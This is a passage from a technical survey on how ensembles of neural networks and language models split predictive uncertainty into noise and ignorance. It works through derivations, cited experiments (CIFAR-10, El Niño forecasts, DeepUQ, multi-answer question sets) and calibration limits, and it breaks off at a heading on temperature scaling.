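KL(θ̂ ‖ θ*) ≈ ½ Σₖ (θ̂ₖ − θ*ₖ)²/θ*ₖ nats

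The variance of θ̂ₖ is θ*ₖ(1 − θ*ₖ)/n, so each label contributes (1 − θ*ₖ)/(2n) on average. With K possible labels, these contributions add up to (K − 1)/(2n):

E(H(θ̂)) ≈ H(θ*) − (K − 1)/(2n) nats

The Miller–Madow correction adds back this amount, which is 0.721/n bits for two labels. The next table compares the approximation with the exact averages for a fair coin and with the average best guess of a learner who starts from the uniform belief.

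| Labels per input | Networks that match the frequencies | First-order formula | Expected entropy, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.279 bits | 0.721 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 0.639 bits | 0.751 bits |
| 4 | 0.781 bits | 0.820 bits | 0.807 bits |
| 10 | 0.924 bits | 0.928 bits | 0.891 bits |

The formula is poor for one or two labels per input and good for ten. With ten labels, the memorising networks are closer to the true value on average than the Bayesian learner, whose estimate for a fair coin is always too low. The formula fails seriously at one label per input, the usual case in image classification. The Bayesian learner's estimate of 0.721 bits comes from its prior, and memorising networks have no substitute for it.

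The shortfall grows with the number of labels that can occur. With ten equally likely labels and 50 observations per input, it is about 9/100 = 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits.

Applying Jain and Bates's expansion to a single input with n labels gives σₖ² = pₖ(1 − pₖ), so the disagreement term under the posterior is again about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. In this example, members trained from different seeds leave out that term because they all match the same frequencies. Their disagreement would be zero even after only ten flips, or one.

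Real networks share weights between inputs, so each prediction also depends on labels from similar inputs. We can calculate the effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. If it can represent the true label probabilities and has d weights fitted to N examples, its average predicted entropy over the training inputs is too low by about d/(2N) nats. With 20 weights and 1,000 examples, the shortfall is only 0.01 nats. If every input has its own K − 1 weights and n labels, the formula becomes (K − 1)/(2n) again. Experiments described later show how the capacity of real networks affects the estimate.

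Memorising can also move noise into the disagreement term at a new input. Suppose the label there is a fair coin flip, but memorising has made each network nearly certain of its prediction, and half predict heads and half tails. The entropy of the mean is correctly 1 bit, but mean member entropy is close to 0 and the disagreement term is close to 1 bit. A researcher would conclude that more data could reduce the uncertainty, even though the label would remain random however many were collected.

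### Underfitting counted as noise

One can prevent memorising by restricting the network or stopping its training early, but a network that cannot follow the true pattern makes the opposite error. Regression with squared error shows this most simply. Suppose the outcome at x has mean f and variance σ², and a network outputs its own mean m and variance v. The usual training loss, leaving out a constant, is

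(y − m)²/(2v) + ½ ln v

To average this over outcomes, write y − m as (y − f) + (f − m). The first part averages to zero and has variance σ², so the average of (y − m)² is σ² + (f − m)². Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to v to zero gives

v = σ² + (f − m)²

The fitted variance equals the true variance plus the squared bias of the predicted mean m, so error in the mean is counted as noise. This derivation treats m as fixed while the outcomes vary. If m has adapted to the training outcomes, which is the regression form of memorising, the residuals are too small, and so is the variance fitted to them.

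The February 2026 version of *Position* gives a different formula in its main text, where the fitted variance equals the expected squared prediction error plus σ². This counts the noise twice, because the expected squared prediction error already includes σ². If the true variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the fitted variance should be 1.25, but the formula gives 2.25. With a perfect mean, it gives 2 instead of 1. The appendix has the correct formula, and the paper's argument depends only on that one.

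Its running example is a curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise for x below about 0.4, and is simple but noisy above that. The networks in the ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and fitted the resulting errors as noise. They also disagreed very little in the oscillating region, because they all smoothed the curve in much the same way. So where the ensemble was most wrong, its estimate of noise was too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was too low.

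| Average over test inputs | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the estimated standard deviation of the noise | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Bias of the predicted mean | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Standard deviation between members, from the average variance | 0.08 | 0.06 |

More data helped on average, but *Position* reports that the ensemble still overestimated the noise in the oscillating region. The same pattern appeared in a real regression dataset and with other methods. A larger ensemble would not have helped, because disagreement between members does not show a bias they all share.

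In classification, a divergence takes the place of the squared bias. Suppose a network cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of nodule, one malignant 90% of the time and the other 30%. Its best prediction is 60% for both, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The true noise is 0.469 bits for the first kind and 0.881 for the second, or 0.675 on average. By the entropy identity, the excess of 0.296 bits is the average divergence of the two true distributions from the network's prediction. If every member makes this prediction, the mean member entropy is 0.971 bits and the disagreement term is zero.

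The classification result is weaker than the regression one. A regression network has a separate variance output that can absorb the error at each input. A classifier's probabilities must represent both its expectation and the label noise, so the excess is guaranteed only on average over the inputs it lumps together. In the earlier example of a bag with nine two-headed coins and one fair coin, a network that cannot tell the coins apart reports 0.286 bits for each, which is too high for the two-headed coins and far too low for the fair one. Even the average result holds only if the prediction matches the frequencies in the group, a condition covered in the discussion of calibration.

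### Agreement without knowledge

Members can also agree on a prediction that is reasonable given their training data and still badly misestimate the noise. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two inputs, 0 and 1. A fair coin flip fixes a hidden bit J before any data exist. Labels at input 0 are fair coin flips independent of J, while the label at input 1 always equals J. All the training data come from input 0, and the learner must predict the label at input 1.

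The true noise at input 1 is 0 bits, because the label there never varies. A learner that understands the set-up should put half its belief on "always 0" and half on "always 1". The expected entropy is then 0 bits and the disagreement term is 1 bit. Data from input 0 never changes these values, but a single label from input 1 shows which rule is true.

If every member of an ensemble predicts (0.5, 0.5) at input 1, the average prediction is right, but the mean member entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement term is 0. Young also considers a noisy version, in which the label at input 1 differs from J with probability ε, and the table includes the case ε = 0.1.

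| Case | Entropy of the mean | Noise estimate | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, right belief | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| No noise, all members predict one half | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| ε = 0.1, right belief | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| ε = 0.1, all members predict one half | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the noisy version, the right belief has the same two candidates as our earlier pair of contradictory networks. The standard reading of that pair is correct here because one candidate is the truth and both have the same entropy. An ensemble drawn faithfully from the belief would contain both kinds of network, but successful training removes the difference between them.

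Young's collapse theorem gives conditions under which this happens for networks trained on many artificial tasks, as TabPFN is. Each task has its own J, and the training loss includes the prediction at input 1. Data from input 0 do not show which value J has in the current task, so a network given only those data minimizes its average loss by predicting an even split. Young assumes that the network can represent this best prediction, that no other prediction does as well, and that training converges to it. Every member then makes the same prediction regardless of its seed, and the disagreement term goes to zero for any number of members. Since the entropy of the mean stays at 1 bit, mean member entropy rises to 1 bit.

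In an experiment with ε = 0.1, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the training ten times. The average disagreement term fell from 0.333 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.531 bits.

Large networks in practice may stop well short of this limit. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports on an ensemble of eight copies of TabICLv2, a network of the same family as TabPFN. The ensemble predicted better than its average member, which would not happen if the members were identical, and the gap persisted through the stages of training while all the members improved. However, the copies had trained for only 27.5% of the steps used for the official model, so longer training might bring them closer together.

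The collapse theorem does not cover the ordinary deep ensemble, whose members train once on one dataset. If all the data come from input 0, the training loss does not directly constrain the prediction at input 1, so many different predictions there fit equally well. Young's second theorem covers such a case: linear regression with more weights than training examples and no noise in the outcomes. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α and descends the gradient of the squared error until it fits the data exactly.

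The slope is always a combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of them. This part keeps its random starting value. If r is the length of the part of a new input x that is perpendicular to the training inputs, the variance between members at x is

α²r²

A Bayesian learner whose prior on the weights has standard deviation τ has a posterior variance of τ²r². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is a setting chosen for training. In Young's simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula matched the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9%. The ensemble and posterior variances agree only when α equals τ, in which case the members are draws from the posterior. This fits the remark in *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* that ensembles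 of linear models can follow the posterior while ensembles of standard networks do not. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also finds that the variance between members differs from established notions of uncertainty when models have more parameters than their data can determine.

The second theorem concerns variance in a linear model, so it does not directly give the mean member entropy of a deep classifier. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that starting weights affect a two-label classifier in a similar way. Let the members' log-odds for the first label, ln(p/(1 − p)), be normally distributed around 0 at an input far from the training data. If the standard deviation is 0.1, almost every member predicts close to one half, and the mean member entropy is 0.998 bits. A standard deviation of 1 gives 0.865 bits, and 10 gives 0.185 bits. The average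 prediction is an even split in all three cases, and the calculation doesn't use the labels at that input. Young expects practical ensembles, with limited training and tuned starting weights, to fall somewhere between the two theorems.

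## Tests against known or measured noise

To measure the error in mean member entropy, researchers need to know the noise from another source. Ordinary datasets don't provide one because they have only one label per input. Some researchers therefore change the data in ways that should affect the noise predictably. Others simulate data, add noise of a chosen size, or collect many labels for each input.

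### Changing the data or the network

Wimmer and colleagues could often work out whether the noise in their experiments should stay the same or rise, though they did not know its true level. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and averaged the uncertainty measures over the test images and three runs.

In their first experiment, they trained the networks on different shares of the training images. The table gives the results as fractions of the maximum entropy, which is 3.32 bits for ten labels.

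| Training images used | CIFAR-10, mean member entropy | CIFAR-10, disagreement term | MNIST, mean member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 | 0.026 |
| 5% | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 | 0.004 |

The CIFAR-10 estimate fell from 0.710 to 0.048 with more training data, although the test images, and therefore their true noise, stayed the same. At least one of these figures must differ from the true average by 0.33 or more, which is 1.1 bits. The standard formula counted three quarters of total uncertainty as noise for the networks trained on only 1% of the photographs, even though they had learned the least, compared with 41% for those trained on all the photographs.

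An exact Bayesian learner expects no average change in its noise estimates as it sees more data, but the estimates can still drift. Its estimates for different test photographs are related, so a learner that wrongly expected the photographs to be noisy would lower all of them together. The fall in estimated noise is therefore clear evidence of large errors in the estimates, but only weak evidence that the ensemble members are poor samples from a posterior distribution.

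Wimmer and colleagues ran the same test with a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws others from a normal distribution centered on its weights. On CIFAR-10, its noise estimate also fell steadily. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 0.009 with 1% of the data to 0.063 with 5%, then fell to 0.022. Of the four cases, only the MNIST result with the Laplace approximation came close to what they had expected, which was that the estimate would approach the truth from below.

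Next they made the data noisier by shrinking the MNIST digits. Shrinking removes information, so it cannot lower the average true noise. Mean member entropy rose from 0.005 at full resolution to 0.529 at a tenth of that (3 × 3 pixels) and 0.762 at a twentieth. The disagreement term never exceeded about 0.012. The noise estimate moved in the right direction, but we cannot check how accurate its values are, because nobody knows the true noise of a 3 × 3 digit.

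In one test, Wimmer and colleagues took artificial data with two features and four classes and changed the labels of up to 75% of the examples at random. If a changed example is equally likely to receive any of the four labels, and the original classes don't overlap, the recorded label has the distribution (0.4375, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.1875) when 75% are changed. Its entropy is 1.88 bits, or 94% of the maximum, and any overlap would raise it. Wimmer and colleagues report that the noise estimate of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, remained moderate even in this case, so by this rough check it must have been far too low. The estimate from an ensemble of small neural networks rose with the share of changed labels, as it should.

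On the same kind of data, they also varied the capacity of the members by allowing deeper trees or more hidden units. The noise estimates fell considerably as capacity grew, especially for the forest. The true noise does not depend on the members' capacity, so at most one of these estimates can be right. Accuracy changed relatively little, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The members were trees and networks with a single hidden layer, each fitted to a random resample of the data, so the result may not fully apply to deep ensembles.

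The last experiments used images of rectangles, which the networks had to classify as tall or wide. Mean member entropy rose when Wimmer and colleagues tested the ensemble on rectangles that were closer to square. They considered this roughly correct because the images lay near the class boundary. However, a rectangle that is slightly taller than it is wide is always tall. If the image shows the difference, its true noise is 0 bits, and the rise reflects the networks' difficulty in detecting it.

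The networks were also tested on irregular polygons, which belong to neither class. Mean member entropy and the disagreement term both rose for the deep ensemble, whereas almost all the increase for the Laplace approximation was in the disagreement term. Because the polygons have no correct label, there is no true noise level to compare with, but the rise in mean member entropy would mislead anyone who took it for noise in the data.

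### Forecasting El Niño in a simulated climate

Decades of climate research have established which forecasts are hard for everyone, so noise estimates can be checked against those findings. McAfee and Barnes used 45 climate model runs for training and testing, plus five for tuning. Each run covers 1850 to 2100, with strong warming in the later decades. They divided the El Niño cycle into four phases that were equally common in the early climate, so guessing is right 25% of the time and the maximum entropy is 2 bits.

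They trained three ensembles of 100 networks on data up to 1949, 2024 and 2098. When they tested all three on the climate before 1950, mean member entropy matched the known patterns well:

- It rose as the forecasts reached further ahead.
- It was higher when the ocean started in a neutral state than when it started in El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña.
- It rose sharply for forecasts that had to pass through the northern spring, a well-known obstacle for all El Niño models.
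- Beyond a year ahead, it was lower for forecasts that started in El Niño than for those that started in La Niña. Other research has found that El Niño turns into La Niña more predictably than the reverse.

Accuracy varied with the estimate as expected, and was still at least 34.9% for predictions two years ahead. This is good evidence that mean member entropy can rank inputs by their noise. It is weaker evidence that the values in bits are correct, because McAfee and Barnes compared patterns and did not measure the noise of any single starting state. In principle, one could measure that noise by restarting a simulation many times from states that share the same three months of ocean data and counting the outcomes.

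The three ensembles also gave roughly equal noise estimates for the early climate, unlike the CIFAR-10 ensembles trained on different amounts of data. But the smallest training set had 20 simulated centuries, or about 24,000 monthly starting points, and the largest was only two and a half times its size. The CIFAR-10 estimates fell most when the data were very scarce.

The estimate became less reliable under warming. McAfee and Barnes had subtracted the average warming from the inputs, but the variability of the ocean and winds also changed. Forecasts began to worsen in the first half of this century, and from about 2040 the members disagreed more, as measured by the variance of their probabilities. Mean member entropy rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead and fell for forecasts more than about ten months ahead. Averaged over all 24 months, it hardly changed, even though the forecasts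 had worsened.

Unfamiliar inputs can move mean member entropy either way. Wimmer and colleagues' polygons raised it, but here the members became slightly more confident, lowering it. McAfee and Barnes suggest that the starting level matters, because the members may not become less confident on unfamiliar inputs when noise is already high.

They argue that the fall at long range cannot mean that the noise itself fell, since the forecasts would then have improved. This does not quite follow, because the forecasts would still get worse if the noise fell by 0.05 bits and the regret rose by 0.10. The fall also appeared in the ensemble that had trained on the warmer climate, so part of it may reflect a real drop in noise. The results do show that a user who relied on mean member entropy alone would have had no warning that the long-range forecasts were getting worse.

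### Adding noise of a known size

A stricter test is to add random noise to clean data, so that the experimenter knows its size. Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, did this for regression with ensembles of ten networks. Each member m predicts a value and a noise variance σₘ², and the noise estimate is the square root of the average variance:

σ = √((1/M) Σₘ σₘ²)

The average of the members' predicted variances is the regression counterpart of mean member entropy, but the two are not interchangeable. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has entropy log₂ σ plus a constant, so averaging the members' entropies averages log₂ σₘ, where σₘ is the standard deviation member m predicts. This average entropy is never higher than the entropy calculated from the average variance.

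Nevin and colleagues used 90,000 training examples from a straight line, y = mx, and 4,500 simulated galaxy images of 32 × 32 pixels, where y was the sum of the pixel values. In both datasets, y ranged from 0 to 2. They added noise either to y or to the inputs, and chose its size so that the resulting standard deviation in y would be 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. They tested every combination, which made twelve experiments.

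The estimate grew with the added noise in all twelve experiments, but it met the study's standard for accuracy in only seven. The ensembles passed four of the six experiments on the straight line and three of the six on galaxy images. On the line, they passed at the medium and high noise levels and slightly overestimated the low level. The largest errors came from images with high pixel noise. Deep evidential regression, which uses one network to predict the parameters of a belief distribution, passed only two of the twelve.

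An estimate passed if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the average prediction, with the standard deviation taken over the predictions across the test set. Since the true noise was the same for every input, any spread in the predictions was an error. Estimates scattered between 0.05 and 0.15 around a true value of 0.1 could pass, while much closer estimates, between 0.011 and 0.012 for a true value of 0.01, would fail. The count of seven therefore does not measure how large the errors were.

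The reference value is also doubtful for noisy images. Nevin and colleagues calculated it with the standard rule for adding independent errors. An image has 1,024 pixels, so if the noise in each has standard deviation σₓ, the noise in their sum has standard deviation √1,024 × σₓ = 32σₓ. But a network that learned that all the light falls in the same 100 pixels could add up only those, and its error would be 10σₓ. The simulated galaxies differed only in size, brightness and orientation, so a good network could use their shape to reduce its error in this way. The noise in y given the noisy image may therefore be well below 32σₓ, and the worst result in the study could be partly due to too high a reference value.

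The tests with noise added directly to y avoid this problem. They support the claim that averaged member variances can approximately recover constant Gaussian noise when data are plentiful and the task is simple. Nevin and colleagues multiplied each example's loss by the standard deviation the network predicted for it, a known remedy for networks that inflate the variance instead of improving the predicted mean. Without this weighting, an ensemble could count more underfitting as noise. Nevin and colleagues also caution that their results do not apply to more complex data, and they did not test noise that varies between inputs, which classifiers usually face.

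### Comparing the estimate with human disagreement

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, using the entropy of human annotators' labels as the reference. Their deep ensembles had five members.

The rank correlation between two measures is 1 if they put the photographs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Twelve of the methods produce several predictions per photograph, so they have both an average entropy and a disagreement term. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between these two terms was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods, including deep ensembles, and reached 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

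Some correlation is expected because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has less experience with them. To measure how much of the correlation this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the annotators' entropy with a measure of disagreement between predictions. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the much higher figures come from the formulas, not the data.

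If the noise estimate measured only noise and the disagreement term measured only ignorance, their correlation should indeed be close to the correlation between noise and ignorance in the data. But 0.45 is only a rough estimate of the correlation in the data, because it uses the models' own disagreement as a stand-in for ignorance and because many photographs have exactly the same annotator entropy, which lowers any rank correlation. A high correlation between the two terms also does not show which of them is the flawed measure.

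Mucsányi and colleagues compared noise estimates with annotator entropy on ImageNet and found a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost every method. For each method that produces several predictions, they tried fourteen ways of turning these into one number, including their average entropy, and reported the best result. The deep ensemble's correlation is therefore roughly an upper limit on what mean member entropy achieved.

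One test of mean member entropy used shallow ensembles, which are closely related to deep ensembles but have several output layers that share the rest of a network. On ImageNet, the mean entropy matched human disagreement, the measure of noise, only about as well as the uncertainty from a single ordinary network did. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than the single network and possibly worse.

A correlation of around 0.4 means that the estimates contain some information about which photographs people disagree about, but put many in the wrong order. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may arise because the networks learned from the original labels, one per photograph, while the annotators answered separately, so their disagreement need not equal the noise in the training labels. Ties also keep the highest possible correlation below 1, by an unknown amount. The results concern only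 order, so the estimates could rank the photographs fairly well and still all be far too low.

Mucsányi and colleagues then tested each estimate on the task usually given to the other. The disagreement term was notably good at predicting human disagreement, and the noise estimate was almost always better than the disagreement term at recognising artificially corrupted photographs. This second result confirms on a large scale what Wimmer and colleagues had seen with polygons, that mean member entropy often rises when the input is unfamiliar.

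In the El Niño forecasts, McAfee and Barnes found a moderate positive correlation between mean member entropy and disagreement at short range, where noise was low. The correlation weakened as the forecasts reached further ahead, and then became negative. Most ImageNet photographs are easy, so members tend to be confident and to agree, which brings both quantities closer to 0. High correlations may therefore be more typical of datasets with little noise than of noisy ones.

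### Questions with several right answers

Language models offer a different test because many questions have more than one correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) examines how uncertainty estimates behave on such questions. The paper uses "aleatoric uncertainty" for what we call true noise, and "epistemic uncertainty" for the regret, which is the extra loss from not knowing the true distribution.

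In one of their examples, every ensemble member is certain of a different answer, although all these answers are equally likely. Memorising networks that split evenly over a coin flip have the same problem. With three members and three answers, the average prediction is exactly right, but the standard reading counts all the noise, log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, as ignorance. The table compares this with a case in which only one of the three answers is ever right.

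| Truth | True noise | Mean member entropy | Regret | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers equally likely | 1.585 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |
| One answer always right | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |

The same ensemble is entirely wrong in the first case and entirely right in the second, and its predictions can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Tomov and colleagues use this example to criticize the disagreement term, but it is an equally strong objection to mean member entropy.

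Common uncertainty measures work well when each question has one right answer, because high entropy then guarantees high regret. The regret in this case is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If there are two possible answers and the prediction has an entropy of at least 0.881 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 0.7, so the regret is at least −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 bits. The disagreement term cannot exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, so a large disagreement term also guarantees high regret.

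Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the model's average loss. Suppose half of a model's predictions have an entropy of at most 0.286 bits, so that their top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the loss is at least −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.32 bits. If the average loss over all predictions is 0.3 bits, such mistakes are at most 0.3/4.32 ≈ 7% of all predictions, or 14% of the low-entropy half. At least 86% of the low-entropy predictions therefore have a regret of at most 0.074 bits.

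Both arguments fail when questions can have several right answers. For any prediction over K answers, the regret is 0 if the prediction equals the true distribution. But at least one answer has a predicted probability of 1/K or less, and if that answer is always right, the regret is at least log₂ K bits. The true noise equals the entropy of the prediction in the first case and 0 in the second. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the prediction can determine the regret or the noise.

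#### The data and the results

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for two existing sets of questions with several answers. They counted how often each answer appears together with the question's key words in English Wikipedia, and used a language model to check that the passage states the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, an entropy of 1.58 bits. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, an entropy of 0.91 bits. The resulting datasets, MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗, have 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, so the noise is 0.

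Their ensemble consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. To estimate each model's distribution, they sampled 30 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. They then measured how often the disagreement term was larger for whichever of two questions had the higher regret. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested both the base models, trained only to predict text, and versions trained further to follow instructions.

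| Questions | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one right answer | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| MAQA∗, several right answers | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| AmbigQA∗, several right answers | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The disagreement term was useful without noise but nearly useless with it. The scores also fell as the entropy of the reference distribution rose. On the most ambiguous questions they dropped below chance, so more disagreement went with less regret, as in the three-member example.

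These scores do not test mean member entropy directly, but there is a link. Let p* be the true distribution and p̄ the average prediction. Splitting both the expected log loss of p̄ and the entropy H(p̄) into their two parts, and subtracting, gives

[H(p*) − mean member entropy] + [regret − disagreement term] = expected log loss − H(p̄)

If the ensemble's total uncertainty matches its expected loss on a question, the right-hand side is 0, and any error in the disagreement term comes with an equal and opposite error in the noise estimate. If the total uncertainty is also wrong, the noise estimate could be more or less accurate than the disagreement term. Tomov and colleagues do not report how well mean member entropy matched the reference noise, so the size of its error on these questions is unknown.

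#### How far to trust the reference distributions

Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers, so no fact about fire makes one more probable than another. The counts describe how often writers mention each one. They are a sensible target for a model that learns to imitate text, but Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies given unlimited data. The counts come from Wikipedia, which stands in for training data that the developers have not published. The comparison leaves out questions with an answer that never appeared in the counts.

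The counts seem fairly stable, since Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions when they repeated the procedure with two other large text collections. They also allowed for small counts by replacing each reference distribution with a Dirichlet belief, which made the reference noise an expected entropy. For the fire triangle, this lowers the noise only from 1.58 to 1.56 bits. The entropy of a single model's answers did even worse at identifying high regret with this looser reference. For Gemma 3 12B on AmbigQA∗, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.56. Errors in the counts are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results.

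The ensemble also differs from a standard one in that its members have different architectures and training data, not just different random seeds. This probably makes them disagree more, so the scores may not apply to several copies of one language model.

After instruction tuning, most of the models' answer distributions had an entropy of almost 0, even for questions with several right answers. If all three models give the same answer every time to the question about the fire triangle, mean member entropy is 0 bits, while the reference noise is 1.58 bits. If each model always gave the same answer but the models differed from one another, the disagreement term would rise and mean member entropy would still be 0. Among the Gemma models, average entropy also fell as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Wimmer and colleagues had also found that noise estimates fell as capacity grew,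 but here the larger models' predictions also came closer to the reference distributions, so some of the entropy in the smaller models' answers must have come from epistemic uncertainty.

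## What calibration and repeated labels can guarantee

Suppose a network predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast for every X-ray in a large group. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations that fit this prediction equally well. In one, every scan is ambiguous and doctors split evenly over each. In the other, half the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, but the network cannot tell them apart. The true noise is 1 bit per scan in the first situation and 0 bits in the second.

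If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "cast" in both situations, so collecting more single labels will never distinguish them. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones, so a modest number of double-labelled scans is enough to tell the two situations apart.

### Limits with one label per input

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a limit for data with two possible labels and one label per input. If a procedure's interval for the label probability at a new input contains the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever process generated the data, then the interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This result assumes that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring.

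To see why, suppose that every input has a label probability of 0.5. In a second case, a single fair coin toss for each possible input fixes its label permanently. Because no input occurs twice, datasets from the two cases have the same distribution. The true probability in the second case is always 0 or 1, so the interval has to cover those values in that case, and therefore in the first case too.

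More data doesn't lower the minimum average length that Barber's formula gives for a 90% interval. If every label probability is 0.5, the minimum is 0.9, out of a possible 1. If every label probability is 0.1, the minimum is 0.5.

The true noise is 1 bit everywhere in the first world and 0 bits everywhere in the second. A procedure that guarantees a lower bound on noise without assumptions must therefore nearly always return 0. Researchers can avoid this limit by assuming, for example, that similar inputs have similar label distributions, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

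Later work has kept the limit for single labels and shown that a second label removes it. Let p̂ be the predicted probability of label 1 and θ₁ the true probability. With one label Y, coded as 0 or 1, the squared error (Y − p̂)² has the average

(θ₁ − p̂)² + θ₁(1 − θ₁)

which mixes the model's error with the noise. With two independent labels, the product (Y₁ − p̂)(Y₂ − p̂) has the average (θ₁ − p̂)², because the noise in one label is unrelated to the noise in the other. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this product to construct informative intervals for the true probability at a randomly chosen input. The intervals are valid without assumptions about the data, even if the model is badly calibrated. For regression, *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) similarly finds that a model trained on single outcomes can estimate only the total uncertainty,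 whereas pairs of outcomes allow it to separate the two parts.

### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

A predictor is calibrated if, among inputs given the same prediction, the labels occur with the predicted frequencies. The 50% prediction is calibrated in both X-ray situations, so calibration cannot show how much of the uncertainty is noise, but it does limit the direction in which an estimate of the noise can be wrong.

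Take all the inputs for which a calibrated ensemble member predicts the distribution q. Their true label distributions average to q, so the entropy identity applies to this group, with the true distributions in place of a learner's candidates. If p(x) is the member's prediction and E averages over all inputs, combining the groups gives

E(H(p(x))) = E(H(θ*)) + E(KL(θ* ‖ p(x)))

The last term, often called the grouping loss, is the information about the label that is in the input but not in the prediction. It cannot be negative, so a calibrated member's average entropy is at least the average noise. The same holds for mean member entropy if every member is calibrated. For the clear X-rays, the overestimate is one bit.

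This inequality concerns averages over inputs, so a calibrated network can still greatly underestimate the noise for a single input, such as the fair coin in a bag of two-headed coins. The inequality also does not cover networks that have memorised their training labels, because these are usually overconfident.

The members and their average prediction cannot all be calibrated if the members disagree. The logarithm's curvature means that the averaged prediction has at most the average log loss of the members. For calibrated members, the average log loss equals the average entropy. Averaged over inputs, therefore,

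ensemble's log loss ≤ mean member entropy ≤ entropy of the mean

When members disagree, the entropy of the mean is strictly higher than mean member entropy, so the ensemble expects a larger loss than it incurs. Now suppose instead that the average prediction is calibrated. Averaging over inputs again, we get

mean member entropy = true noise + information discarded by the average prediction − disagreement term

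The estimate is then right on average only if the members' disagreement equals the information lost in their average prediction. For the clear X-rays, that disagreement would have to be 1 bit. One label per scan is not enough to confirm this, because the same ensemble would be wrong by 1 bit if the scans were ambiguous.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter test that still needs only one label per input. It groups inputs by the whole belief and requires the label frequency in each group to match the belief's mean. This can expose errors that cancel when inputs with different beliefs but the same mean are pooled. But a belief certain of 50% and a belief split evenly between 0% and 100% would both pass for either group of X-rays, although their expected entropies are 1 bit and 0 bits. Hoarau also writes the condition as an equality between the belief's variance and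 the average squared distance of its candidates from the observed frequency. If the mean is right, that equality holds whatever the variance is, so the test cannot show whether the belief has the right spread.

### An upper bound from held-out loss

The expected log loss on new data is an upper bound on the average noise, even without calibration or repeated labels, because a prediction's expected log loss equals the true noise plus the regret, which is never negative. Ahdritz and colleagues split the average regret into two nonnegative parts, the grouping loss and an error that is zero when the predictor is calibrated.

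We can estimate the log loss from one held-out label per input. Suppose a task has two labels and we keep all predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, so no single loss exceeds 6.64 bits. With 10,000 independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a margin of 0.081 bits at 95% confidence. If the measured log loss is 0.30 bits, the average noise is at most 0.381 bits at that confidence. The same method works for any subgroup chosen in advance, such as the scans from one hospital, though a smaller subgroup has a wider margin.

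A better predictor gives a tighter upper bound on the average noise. With calibrated members, the ensemble's log loss lies between the average noise and the average of mean member entropy, so it estimates the average noise at least as well as that average does. Mean member entropy can still be useful for comparing individual inputs, but the log-loss bound doesn't show whether it ranks them correctly.

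### Temperature scaling

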